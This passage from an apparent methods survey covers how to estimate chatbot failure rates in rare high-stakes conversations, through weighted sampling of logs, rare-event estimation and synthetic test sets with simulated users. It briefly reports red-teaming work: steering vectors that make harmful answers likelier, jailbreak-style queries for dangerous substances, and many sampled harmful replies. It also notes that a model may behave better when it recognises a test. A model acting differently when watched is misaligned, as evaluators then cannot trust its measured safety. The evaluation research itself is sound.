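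If the failure rate were the same in both parts, Neyman's formula would also put about 70% of the labels in the unflagged part for estimating the overall conditional failure rate. But labeling those 7,000 conversations would find only 0.7 cases on average, too few to show how the model handles them. Evaluators with both goals can split the labels evenly and report a weighted prevalence for the whole log and an unweighted failure rate for the flagged cases.

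### Sampling by score

Most screeners produce a score rather than a yes or no, so an evaluator can make higher-scoring conversations more likely to be selected. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has sampled content this way every day for over a year at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. The system estimates what share of users' views go to content that breaks a given rule.

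The system makes an item's chance of selection proportional to

*C*^ν × (*s*^γ + ε),

where *C* is the number of times users viewed the item that day and *s* is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection. Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant ε guarantees that even an item with the lowest possible score can enter the sample. In a chat log, *C* could be the number of messages in each conversation if the aim were to estimate a share of messages.

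A language model then labels the sampled items, and the system weights each label by the inverse of the item's probability of being sampled. In three policy areas, adding the risk score raised the share of rule-breaking items in the sample 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8-fold compared with sampling by views alone. Dobi and colleagues don't publish the rates, so outsiders can't tell how rare these violations were.

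They also ran simulations with public settings, using 10,000 labels and 300,000 invented items, 0.5% of which broke the rules. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%, but at 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1. With an exponent that high, nearly all the labels go to the items with the highest scores, and the few violations found among the rest carry very large weights.

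A common warning sign is the effective sample size, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced. If *w* is the weight of each sampled item, then

effective sample size = (sum of *w*)² / (sum of *w*²).

The effective sample size equals the number of items when all the weights are equal, and is much smaller when a few weights are very large. In the simulations, it fell to about 8% of the number of labels when γ was 2, and about 1% when γ was 4.

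Kish's formula measures how much unequal weights reduce the precision of an estimate unrelated to the screener's flags, such as the share of conversations in French. It doesn't measure the precision of the prevalence estimate. In the example with an even split, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 5,200, but the sample is as informative about prevalence as 43,000 random conversations. This is why raising γ from 1 to 2 could narrow the interval even though the effective sample size fell sharply.

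The interval can also widen while the effective sample size hardly changes. This happened when Dobi and colleagues made the simulated risk score much less accurate. The interval became 63% wider, though the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average. The number of violations in the sample did fall, so their dashboards show both that number and the effective sample size.

### What can go wrong

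The most serious mistake is to label only the conversations the screener flags. In the example, 10,000 labels from the flagged part would give an estimate of about 900 cases, with a narrow 95% confidence interval of roughly 820 to 980 that doesn't contain the true number. Labeling the 10,000 conversations with the highest scores causes the same problem, because the rest have no chance of being selected and no weighting can account for them.

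Researchers can sometimes check what a screener leaves out. Sharma and colleagues ran both their screener and their full classifiers on 5,000 conversations that users had rated. The screener excluded 78.4% of the conversations but kept almost 90% of the moderate and severe cases. It lost mild cases more often. Applying these results to conversations that nobody rated assumes that the screener works equally well on them. The clinicians who audited the Ash chatbot avoided that assumption by reading a random sample of the conversations they wanted to describe.

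Even an evaluator who samples both parts can be misled if the unflagged sample contains no cases. If the evaluator labels 5,000 unflagged conversations, this happens about 60% of the time. The estimate is then around 900, with a margin of error that doesn't account for any missed cases. The other 40% of the time, the unflagged sample contains at least one case, which raises the estimate to about 1,100 or higher. As a result, intervals meant to contain the true number 95% of the time would contain it only about 75% of the time.

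If the unflagged sample contains no cases, the evaluator can use the rule of three instead, and report that the screener catches about 900 cases in the log and misses up to about 590 (3/5,000 of the unflagged part).

Better ways of choosing what to label can help when intervals are too narrow. In simulated audits by Yue and Vance, their method's 95% intervals were reliable with as few as 250 human labels, while those from PPI++ contained the true value in only 55% of audits in the worst case. But they were estimating trends, and at least 7.6% of the comments in each collection were toxic or otherwise counted as positives, so the results don't show that the method would work at a prevalence of 0.1%.

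#### Unknown chances of selection

To calculate the weights, an evaluator needs to know each sampled conversation's chance of selection. Someone who collects transcripts from user complaints, or picks interesting ones by hand, can't calculate that chance. Removing duplicates or short conversations after drawing the sample also changes what the sample represents, unless the evaluator applies the same rule to the whole log.

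*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) tested a judge that labels chatbot responses for risks of psychological harm. Because positive examples were rare, the researchers used stratified sampling and balanced positives and negatives when choosing responses for a human annotator. The judge agreed with the annotator on 92.4% of 2,959 labels. The researchers warn that this figure describes agreement in their targeted sample, not accuracy across all responses. Estimating accuracy across all responses from this sample would require knowing each response's chance of selection.

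Averages from an oversampled set can be misleading unless researchers use the known chances of selection to weight them. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, drew equal numbers of real companion-chatbot conversations from groups of very different sizes. The rarest group makes up 3.6% of the population but 33.3% of the sample. If 50% of conversations in that group and 10% of the rest had some feature, the sample's unweighted average would be 23%, while the weighted average would be 11%. The researchers also left out conversations in which the user had nothing deeply personal to disclose, and they note that the set therefore can't give an unbiased estimate of how much people disclose.

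*RealCompanion* (2026), which tests how well models understand a person from long conversation histories, keeps a better record of its sampling. It has one sample drawn without regard to whether a message requires memory of earlier conversations, and another enriched with messages that do require it. Each item is permanently labeled with the sample it came from, and the paper reports results for the two samples separately. In the first sample, 3.4% of messages referred to something from much earlier, close to the 3.7% found in a separate check of 11,369 messages. The paper also found that you can't tell whether a message requires memory from the message and the text around it. For a category like that, a screener that reads only the nearby text can't do much better than chance, so oversampling the messages it flags brings little benefit.

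#### Very large weights and labelling mistakes

A conversation with a large weight can strongly affect the estimate. If the evaluator labels 9,000 flagged conversations and only 1,000 unflagged ones, each labeled unflagged conversation represents 980. About 90% of such samples would contain no cases among the unflagged conversations and give an estimate near 900. Most of the others would contain one, raising the estimate to about 1,880. Neither result is close to the true count of 1,000, and the estimate is right only on average.

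Weighting also magnifies labelling mistakes. Suppose the judge labelling the even split wrongly marks one in 1,000 ordinary conversations as high-stakes. It would make about five such mistakes among the 5,000 unflagged conversations. Each has a weight of 196, so together they would add about 980 false cases and nearly double the estimate. The same error rate among the flagged conversations would add only about 20.

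A person can easily reduce this problem by reading every apparent case the judge finds in the unflagged sample, since there will be only five or six. Similarly, when Pinterest's estimate moves unexpectedly, experts review the positive labels that influence it most. Dobi and colleagues also have people review a random part of each day's sample, which can reveal cases that the model missed.

#### Screeners that catch the easy cases

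A screener is most likely to flag people who state their problem plainly. It may miss someone who writes "I've sorted out who gets the dog" after weeks of talking about despair, or who uses slang or a private code. The cases it misses can therefore differ from the ones it catches, and a chatbot may misunderstand the same messages the screener does.

Suppose the model fails in 10% of the 900 cases the screener catches and in 50% of the 100 it misses. The true conditional failure rate is then (90 + 50) / 1,000 = 14%, but an evaluator who studied only flagged conversations would report 10%. More than a third of the failures (50 of 140) would be in the cases the screener missed.

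A chatbot can correctly interpret messages that its screener misses, as Ash did with coded messages that its safety classifier didn't flag. Those messages came from a single user, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

Labelling unflagged conversations at random finds indirect cases slowly, since 10,000 of them would contain only about one. A second screener that works differently, perhaps by reading the whole conversation instead of single messages, can help. Suppose it flags another 50,000 conversations and catches 60 of the 100 missed cases. Labelling 10,000 of these would find about 12 indirect cases. The prevalence estimate improves less. With 10,000 labels divided optimally among the three parts, its relative error falls only from 14% to 12%. The remaining 930,000 conversations still need some labels, because both screeners could miss the same kind of language.

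### Reweighting a public log to match current use

Weights can also make a public log resemble a chatbot's real traffic more closely. Here the evaluator didn't choose the sample and doesn't know anyone's chance of appearing in it. But if a company has published how its users' conversations divide among topics, the evaluator can give each topic its correct share:

adjusted rate = sum over topics of (topic's share of current use × rate within the topic in the public log).

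This is the same as weighting each conversation by its topic's share of current use divided by that topic's share of the log.

The gaps that Ma and colleagues found between Australian WildChat and OpenAI's global figures show how this works. The shares below cover conversations unrelated to work, and the high-stakes rates are invented:

| Topic | Share of WildChat | Share of ChatGPT use | Weight | High-stakes rate |
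|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-expression | 40.7% | 11.0% | 0.27 | 1% |
| Practical guidance | 7.7% | 31.3% | 4.06 | 2% |
| Everything else | 51.6% | 57.7% | 1.12 | 0.1% |

Weighting raises the rate from 0.61% to 0.79%. By Kish's formula, 10,000 conversations with these weights give about the same precision as 5,100 equally weighted ones, mainly because each practical-guidance conversation counts about four times.

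The adjustment is correct only if conversations within a topic are high-stakes equally often in WildChat and on ChatGPT, which is a strong assumption. People who avoid putting private problems on a public site may still use it for recipes and study plans, so "practical guidance" conversations in WildChat could be much less serious than those on ChatGPT. If 4% of ChatGPT's practical guidance conversations were high-stakes instead of 2%, the true overall rate would be 1.42%, and the adjusted estimate would be little better than the unadjusted one. Adjusting failure rates also requires the model to do equally well on each topic's conversations in both places.

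Dividing conversations into narrower topics makes the assumption more believable, because a question about medication is more like other questions about medication than like practical guidance in general. But narrow topics contain fewer conversations, and some will get very large weights. The company must also publish detailed shares, and the company and the evaluator must label topics the same way. The shares also go out of date. OpenAI's figures end in June 2025, so an evaluator who wants to match a chatbot's use in late 2026 needs newer ones.

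Weighting can't make up for a kind of conversation that is missing from the log. If nobody on the public site uploaded an eviction notice and asked what to do, a narrow topic for eviction notices would have a zero share of the log, and calculating its weight would require dividing by zero. The evaluator would at least see the gap. If eviction notices belong to a broad topic such as practical guidance, the calculation runs without any warning, and the weight that should cover them is applied to conversations about recipes and study plans.

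### Rare situations and rare responses

A model's failures can be rare because the situation that triggers them is rare or because the model seldom gives the bad response. For example, a model might fail nearly every time someone uses a coded phrase that few people use, or it might give a dangerous answer to a common question once in 10,000 attempts. Oversampling a log finds more of the rare situations, but each replayed conversation usually gets only one reply, which is unlikely to reveal a rare response. Several groups have studied one or both kinds of rarity using importance sampling or other methods.

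Importance sampling applies the idea behind stratified sampling to any process that generates examples. The researcher draws each example *x* from a distribution *q* in which the event of interest is more common than in the ordinary distribution *p*, then multiplies the result by *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*). In the earlier example, each draw was about half as likely to pick a given unflagged conversation as an ordinary random draw would be, so the ratio was 1.96. The log had 100 conversations for every label, so the weight was 1.96 × 100 = 196.

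#### Searching for rare inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) samples rare situations, since its models always give the same output for the same input and only the input varies. Wu and Hilton fed random strings of eight kinds, such as Python code or English words, to very small language models with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often each model would produce a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They ran each model on about 4 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

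Their importance sampling methods find inputs that make the target token more likely by using the model's gradients, which show how changing each part of the input would affect the output. Activation extrapolation instead records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. Importance sampling was more accurate, and the best version of each approach clearly beat ordinary random sampling.

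Importance sampling fails if the search never finds an input that triggers the event. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that it often estimates a probability of zero for the rarest targets. Their alternative, which works on the model's activations rather than on text, reaches the event through a series of easier steps. If one activation in 100 passes the first threshold, one in 100 of those passes the second, and one in 100 of those produces the target, the probability is one in a million. This method was more accurate than the best earlier activation method for the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate for the two-layer one. The earlier method tends to overestimate, so it could do better when the scoring penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates.

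Both studies use random strings as inputs and a single token as the output, so they are far from real conversations. Nobody can calculate the probability of a given person's message in a usage log, so the ratio *p* / *q* is usually unavailable unless the evaluator samples from the log itself.

#### Forecasting from many queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses both kinds of rarity. The researchers draw ordinary queries without oversampling any, measure how likely each one is to produce a bad response, and extrapolate to rarer queries that would be more likely to produce one than any in the sample.

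If *p* is the probability that a query produces the bad response, they convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share scoring above ψ falls roughly along a straight line:

log(share of queries above ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*.

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst query among 90,000, they find the score that the line predicts one in 90,000 queries will exceed.

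They tried this on queries that a version of Claude wrote to get instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the test sizes, 72% of forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

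A factor of ten is a wide margin, but random sampling would often give no estimate at all. The method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. An evaluator could approximately meet this condition by using recent conversations from a company's log. If users start asking for a new kind of help, the fitted line can't predict it. In most of their tests, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one specific harmful answer or keyword, because repeatedly sampling whole answers took a lot of computation.

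#### Sampling rare responses

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce that expense when sampling rare responses to a fixed query. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding to its internal activations a vector that makes harmful answers more likely. They then sample answers from the unsafe version, have a judge decide which are harmful, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

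This method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The unsafe version must be able to produce every answer the original model could give, because weighting can't account for a harmful answer that has no chance of being sampled. Weighting also can't restore a topic missing from a public log.

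The researchers also show that testing only one answer per request can miss harmful ones. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It gave harmful answers to only 1.6% of them when it chose its most likely words, but 74.0% produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random attempts. Rewording a request could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, another open model, the probability of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia rose from about one in a million to 19% under the riskiest of 25 rewordings they tried.

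An evaluator who wants only an average failure rate can take one reply from each of many conversations, because the average reflects both the differences between conversations and the randomness in the replies. Sampling several replies to each conversation becomes useful when high-stakes conversations are scarce. With 225 cases from an enriched sample, the evaluator could estimate the probability of a bad reply in each one and find conversations where the model usually answers well but occasionally gives dangerous advice. Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial chatbots.

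In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) also sample rare responses to a fixed prompt, but their method needs only the model's text. They used TinyStories-8M, a tiny model that writes children's stories, and asked how often it would continue a story about a rhinoceros in language that is very hard to read. Their program repeatedly cuts a continuation at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and tends to keep endings that are harder to read. Formulas from statistical physics then correct for this bias.

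The researchers allowed both methods about 400 million tokens, and this one could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could. The estimates for the most extreme texts might still change substantially with more computation, though the researchers think they are of the right size. Some of those texts were meaningless strings that repeated "ru" dozens of times, which the readability formula scored as very difficult. A safety judge could make similar errors, and a search for extreme scores will tend to find them.

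The method also works best when the score changes gradually, so that the program can move towards the rare event in small steps. Readability scores change gradually, but a judge that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't show whether the program is getting closer. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a smoother measure that correlates with the property of interest.

None of these studies used conversations from a real usage log. To apply their methods to one, an evaluator could oversample high-stakes conversations and estimate the probability of a bad reply in each, using repeated or importance-sampled replies to account for how rare bad replies are. The evaluator would then multiply each probability by the conversation's sampling weight, add the results, and divide by the number of conversations in the log. The weights would account for how rare high-stakes conversations are.

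## Test sets of selected hard cases and synthetic conversations

Many safety tests use logged conversations that earlier models handled badly, or new conversations written for the test. Either method can quickly produce hundreds of conversations about suicide or medication errors, while a random sample of the same size might contain none. But because the conversations are selected or written this way, evaluators can't weight the results to represent a whole usage log.

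### OpenAI's tests for sensitive conversations

OpenAI compared its October 2025 update to GPT-5 with the August version on three sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations each. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built such tests around cases where its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses. An automated judge measured how often each version's replies complied with OpenAI's policies:

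| Subject | August version | October version | Fall in failures on the test | Estimated fall in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | About 80% |

The October version did better on all three subjects in both the tests and the traffic estimates, but on two of them the improvement was much larger in the tests. OpenAI warns that the test error rates don't represent average traffic. It chose the cases for their difficulty, so the real failure rate for users with signs of psychosis is probably below the 8% on the first set.

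Clinicians also compared the October version with GPT-4o, an older model, and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers. Their agreement rate of 71% to 77% also gives a rough idea of how often a single clinician is wrong. If each clinician departs from the correct verdict with probability *e*, independently of the others, two of them agree with probability

1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*),

which puts *e* between 13% and 18%. A typical clinician would then mark down more than one in ten faultless answers. The judge's failure rates for the October version, 3% to 9%, are lower than that. They may measure compliance with OpenAI's policies precisely, but they can't measure good care more precisely than clinicians can agree on what it is.

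The scores also depend on the version of the test. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published two weeks later, the same August version of the model scored 69% on emotional reliance instead of 51%. OpenAI had said the new tests might change, so it probably revised the conversations or the judge.

### Why old failures flatter a new model

A model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so some of the failures in a log are due to chance. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of giving a bad reply in each of 10,000 conversations. An evaluator collects the roughly 1,000 conversations where it failed and tests a new model on them that has the same 10% failure rate. The new model fails in about 100, so the success rate appears to rise from 0% to 90% purely because of regression to the mean.

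Having the old model answer the selected conversations again fixes this, since it would then score about 90% too. OpenAI says it ran the August version on the mental health and emotional reliance sets after building them, so luck probably explains little of the published improvement.

Rerunning the old model doesn't help if the two models reliably fail in different places. Suppose each always fails on 5% of a log, and 2% of the log defeats both. Their failure rates are:

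| Model | Whole log | Cases the old model failed | Cases the new model failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 5% | 100% | 40% |
| New | 5% | 40% | 100% |

The models are equally reliable, but either can look much better than the other, depending on whose failures the evaluator collects.

Phang, Chen and colleagues found this effect in tests of language understanding (*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, 2021). They used 18 models in turn to filter out easy questions. Stronger filters generally left questions that were harder for every model, but scores fell most for models built on the same base as the filter. The ranking of models also changed with the choice of filter. Filtering also left a larger share of questions on which human annotators disagreed. If the same happens with mental health conversations, selecting hard cases will favor those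 on which clinicians disagree.

OpenAI's results may show the same bias. GPT-5 Thinking, a separate model from the same family, scored 47% on the mental health set, while the August version of the default model scored 25%. If most of the cases were ones the default model had failed, some of that gap would appear even if the two models were equally good. But OpenAI doesn't say which models' failures it used, and GPT-5 Thinking may simply be better.

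Selected cases can also make a new model look worse. OpenAI's tests typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from past models, so the new model has to recover from mistakes it might never have made. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly lower than GPT-5 Thinking on emotional reliance (79% against 81%), but early measurements with real users showed an improvement with high statistical confidence. Williams and colleagues likewise found that Challenging Prompts, a similar set, predicted the direction of only 7 of 13 large changes in production.

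Selecting cases with several models reduces the bias towards any one of them. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, used six models to choose hard questions and then tested a seventh that was not used in the selection. Models of medium ability scored within 3 percentage points of the average for the six, and the ranking of models was the same as on the full set of questions. However, the difficulty didn't last. The selection aimed for scores between 47% and 75%, but seven weeks after the group of models was fixed, only 29 of 108 models scored in that range. The questions were multiple-choice, so the method may work less well for conversations.

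Another remedy is to ignore past failures when selecting questions. *Scales++* (2025) calls it a "fragile assumption" that future models will fail where their predecessors did, and it selects questions by the mental skills they require. Using 0.25% of the questions in one large collection, it predicted models' scores on the full collection with an average error of 3.2%. An evaluator could similarly select high-stakes conversations by situation and severity, without looking at how any model responded.

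Low scores on a selected set are easy to misread, because an answer can miss half of a long checklist without being worse than a doctor would give. For *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) built a Chinese medical test with 30 grading criteria per case and dropped cases where the combined score of three models was above 50%. The 11 models they then tested met 40% to 52% of the criteria, while physicians who answered 285 of the cases met 34%. Other physicians graded the physicians' answers and a GPT-5.1 judge graded the models' answers, so these figures don't show that the models were better than the doctors.

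### Writing conversations that the log lacks

Synthetic conversations can cover situations that are too rare, or too private, to collect from a log. Making a test set from them usually involves five steps:

1. **Choose the seeds.** A seed is the basic situation, such as a person who has taken a double dose of medicine. It can come from a logged conversation or from a list of situations that matter.
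2. **Vary them.** Change the medicine, the person's tone, the length of the conversation and the language.
3. **Write the text.** A person or a language model writes the conversation up to the point where the tested model replies, or a second model plays the user and responds to each reply.
4. **Filter.** Remove duplicates, contradictions and conversations that nobody would plausibly have.
5. **Check with experts.** Have doctors, lawyers or other specialists confirm what is at stake and define a good answer.

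Varying the double-dose seed across four medicines, three tones, two lengths and five languages would produce 120 conversations, but these would be much less informative than 120 unrelated ones. If the correlation between a model's failures on any two versions is 0.5, the formula for repeated messages from one user gives an effective sample size of 120 / (1 + 119 × 0.5) ≈ 2. Adding a new situation therefore usually improves the test more than adding another version of an old one.

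Some researchers generate seeds from a grid. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) combines psychiatric conditions with ways a chatbot might make them worse. One simulated user is depressed and plays down any suicidal thoughts, and another suspects they are being watched and wants the chatbot to confirm it. Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, started from people's accounts of their own experiences and varied 122 features, including past risk, willingness to seek help and how openly the person discloses a problem. The 200 cases cover suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, with 40 that involve no risk.

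#### How OpenAI made HealthBench

HealthBench is an OpenAI test of 5,000 health conversations with members of the public or health professionals. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench, most of the conversations are synthetic. Physicians listed types of situation, and a language-model pipeline turned them into conversations. The rest came from physicians' attempts to provoke bad answers and from a Google dataset of common health searches. The conversations were filtered for relevance, realism and consistency, and then 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote grading criteria for each one.

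The mix of cases therefore reflects the physicians' list and the makers' choices, so it doesn't measure how often people ask about each problem. The score also depends heavily on which cases an evaluator uses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 51.4 out of 100 on all of HealthBench, 22.9 on the 1,000 cases selected for difficulty, and 94.7 on a subset graded by criteria that several physicians had validated. Longer answers also tend to meet more criteria, so OpenAI now subtracts about 3 points from the full HealthBench score for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

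A later version, HealthBench Professional, uses conversations that clinicians had with a chatbot. Its makers selected 525 test cases, some of them deliberately adversarial, from 15,079 of these conversations, as *MDIA* (2026) reports. The conversations are real, but the selected 3.5% are not a random sample of what clinicians ask.

A large collection of tests can still have too few cases of an important kind. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) examined the queries in health benchmarks and found 73 about suicidal thoughts (0.39%) and 36 about self-harm (0.19%). Most came from online forum posts, and only 9 of the 73 were in conversational tests. Even if a model answered all nine well, its failure rate on similar cases could be as high as 34%, calculated with the exact binomial method.

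#### How many examples a screener needs

Evaluators also use synthetic conversations to train the screeners that search a log. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how many synthetic conversations are needed to train a probe, the kind of small classifier that McKenzie and colleagues built to detect high-stakes conversations. He trained probes to recognise high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instructions.

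Four language models wrote the training conversations, and Checkervarty trained each probe on between 10 and 590 of them. He tested the probes on 6,462 conversations from 14 collections, four of them for high-stakes situations. The score was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. He then fitted a curve to the scores:

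*A*(*n*) = *L* + (*U* − *L*) / (1 + (*n*/*m*)^(−*k*)).

Here *n* is the number of training conversations, *L* the starting score, *U* the score the curve approaches, and *k* the curve's steepness. *m* is the number of conversations at which the probe has made half of its eventual gain. The median *m* was 22 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for following instructions.

The difference came mainly from how well one kind of conversation could replace another in the training data. When the training data was the same kind as the test collection, probes for all three concepts made half their gain with only about 7 to 11 examples. Without the matching kind, such as doctor–patient dialogues, high-stakes probes still made 95% of their gain, but instruction probes made only about two-thirds.

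A few dozen examples can therefore bring a high-stakes probe close to its limit, but that limit depends on the quality of the data. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 with 590 examples when the prompts described the kinds of test conversation, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 when the prompts gave only a general definition of high stakes. Probes trained on real examples from the test collections reached 0.98. Across the three concepts, having a model write prompts from real samples raised the score by up to 0.23, which supports using real conversations as seeds.

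These results are about training a screener, and a test set needs more cases of each kind than a screener's training set does. A probe trained on medical notes may also recognize high-stakes legal questions, but a chatbot that gives good medical advice can still give bad legal advice, so an evaluator who wants to measure both needs enough conversations about each.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

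OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate extended conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI used them to test GPT-5.5 Instant, with a model playing a difficult user and a judge grading every reply. GPT-5.5 Instant complied with OpenAI's policies in 99.9% of replies about mental health and 91.3% of those about self-harm. GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant had both scored 100% on mental health, so that part of the test could no longer show improvement.

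Even when 91.3% of replies comply, many conversations can include at least one that doesn't. If a conversation has 20 replies and failures are independent, the chance that all 20 comply is 0.913²⁰, or about 16%. Failures probably cluster in particular conversations, which would make the share of conversations without a failure higher, but OpenAI doesn't report that share.

The results are only useful if the simulated users behave like real ones. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked this for VERA-MH, a test created by the mental health company Spring Health. Models played ten invented people in 90 conversations. On a scale from 1 to 5, clinicians gave the simulated users an average of 3.4 for how realistic they seemed as people with mental health problems and 2.9 for how they communicated. The clinicians' most common complaint was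 repetition.

The simulated users also often didn't behave as instructed. The researchers specified how openly each one should disclose suicidal thoughts, but clinicians' ratings matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. Ratings of suicide risk matched 71.6% of the time, and in 90% of the mismatches the clinician saw less risk than intended. A chatbot could therefore be marked down for missing a danger that clinicians couldn't see either. Labeling the finished conversations, rather than relying on the levels set in the prompts, avoids this problem.

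Vowels and colleagues compared simulated users with real ones, using 50 voice conversations between people and a mental health chatbot called Amanda. They compared the texts numerically and found substantial overlap. But the original studies had excluded anyone at risk, so the comparison covers only conversations without risk, while 160 of the 200 K-Bench cases involve risk.

*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) found that synthetic conversations had about the same average emotional tone as real counselling sessions, but synthetic users hedged more, used a wider vocabulary, and had emotions that changed much less from one turn to the next. If real distress rises and falls, a simulated user whose mood barely changes won't test whether a chatbot notices when someone gets worse.

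*VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the Spring Health test, notes that counselling sessions are an imperfect reference because people talk to counsellors differently from how they type to chatbots. It adds that nobody has settled what clinicians should compare simulated users with. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), people wrote shorter, blunter messages to AI assistants than to human agents, with a slightly narrower vocabulary. The vocabulary of synthetic users may therefore differ even more from that of real chatbot users than the comparison with counselling suggests.

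None of these studies compares simulated chatbot users in crisis with real ones. *DelusionEval* (2026) notes that no earlier tests of chatbots and delusions used real user–chatbot data.

#### Users who are too polite or know too much

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) tested AI agents on everyday tasks. Simulated users used words such as "please" or "thank you" in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for real users. Telling the simulator to be less polite reduced some of the differences.

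*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared users' real messages in WildChat with messages that models wrote in their place, after the chatbot had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

Luna, which simulated the user, mainly reacted to whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a false belief, Luna often disputed that belief, even though it was supposed to hold it. Luna did this in 10 of 20 such conversations, and no real user did. This could undermine a test of delusions, because a simulated user who abandons the delusion gives the chatbot fewer chances to reinforce it.

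Showing Luna real users' replies to similar challenges or endorsements didn't fix the problem. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the chatbot agreed, made challenges affect it about as much as they affect real users. Luna still disputed most challenges it judged wrong. Two Claude models reacted to challenges more like people do, although they pushed back too often overall. An evaluator should check each simulator against real replies before using it. The study covers general conversations and relies on model judges, so a simulator that passes such a check may still play a suicidal user badly.

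### Giveaway words and missing context

Synthetic high-stakes messages often contain words that make the danger obvious. If every dangerous case contains "emergency" or "overdose", a model can do well by reacting to those words, and the test won't measure how it handles the same danger described casually. McKenzie and colleagues removed giveaway words from their synthetic data, but Checkervarty found that filtering generated conversations by their vocabulary made no difference to his probes.

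Matched pairs address the problem more directly. Most of Checkervarty's collections for harmful replies pair the same user message with one harmful and one harmless reply, so a probe that reacts only to the topic can't do better than chance. To test for stakes, an evaluator could pair a message about taking a blood pressure pill twice with one about taking a vitamin C tablet twice. A good chatbot would respond differently to the two, although the wording is almost identical.

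Instructions to the simulator can also make its messages less dramatic. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses prompts that tell the simulator to write "flat, functional, and unpolished" messages, such as a request for help choosing a font. The simulated user starts with ordinary requests and reveals small signs of trouble later. But simulators can fail to follow instructions about disclosure, as the VERA-MH results show, so researchers still need to check the finished conversations.

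In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026), a model divides a real online post into chronological fragments, keeping the author's words, and the researchers send them to the chatbot one at a time. This preserves details and context that a generated message might leave out. However, the next fragment stays the same whatever the chatbot replies, so the conversation continues even when a real person would have stopped after a cold answer. Neither fragments nor simulated users are good for testing everything, so an evaluator can use fragments to test how a chatbot handles real language and simulated users to test how it handles reactions.

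A model may also behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. The best-supported remedy is to start from logged messages, since GPT-5.2 rarely recognised the replays by Williams and colleagues as tests. However, using a simulated user to continue the conversation could reintroduce the problem.

### When the same model writes the test and grades it

In K-Bench, GPT-4o both plays the patient and judges the conversation. If it treats a certain kind of hint as too vague to indicate danger, it may seldom write such hints and may also fail to penalize chatbots for missing them. Vowels and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with clinicians' consensus and found exact agreement on 94.2% of items, but only 77.5% on the severity of suicide risk. This comparison can reveal bad grading, but not situations that the simulator never produces.

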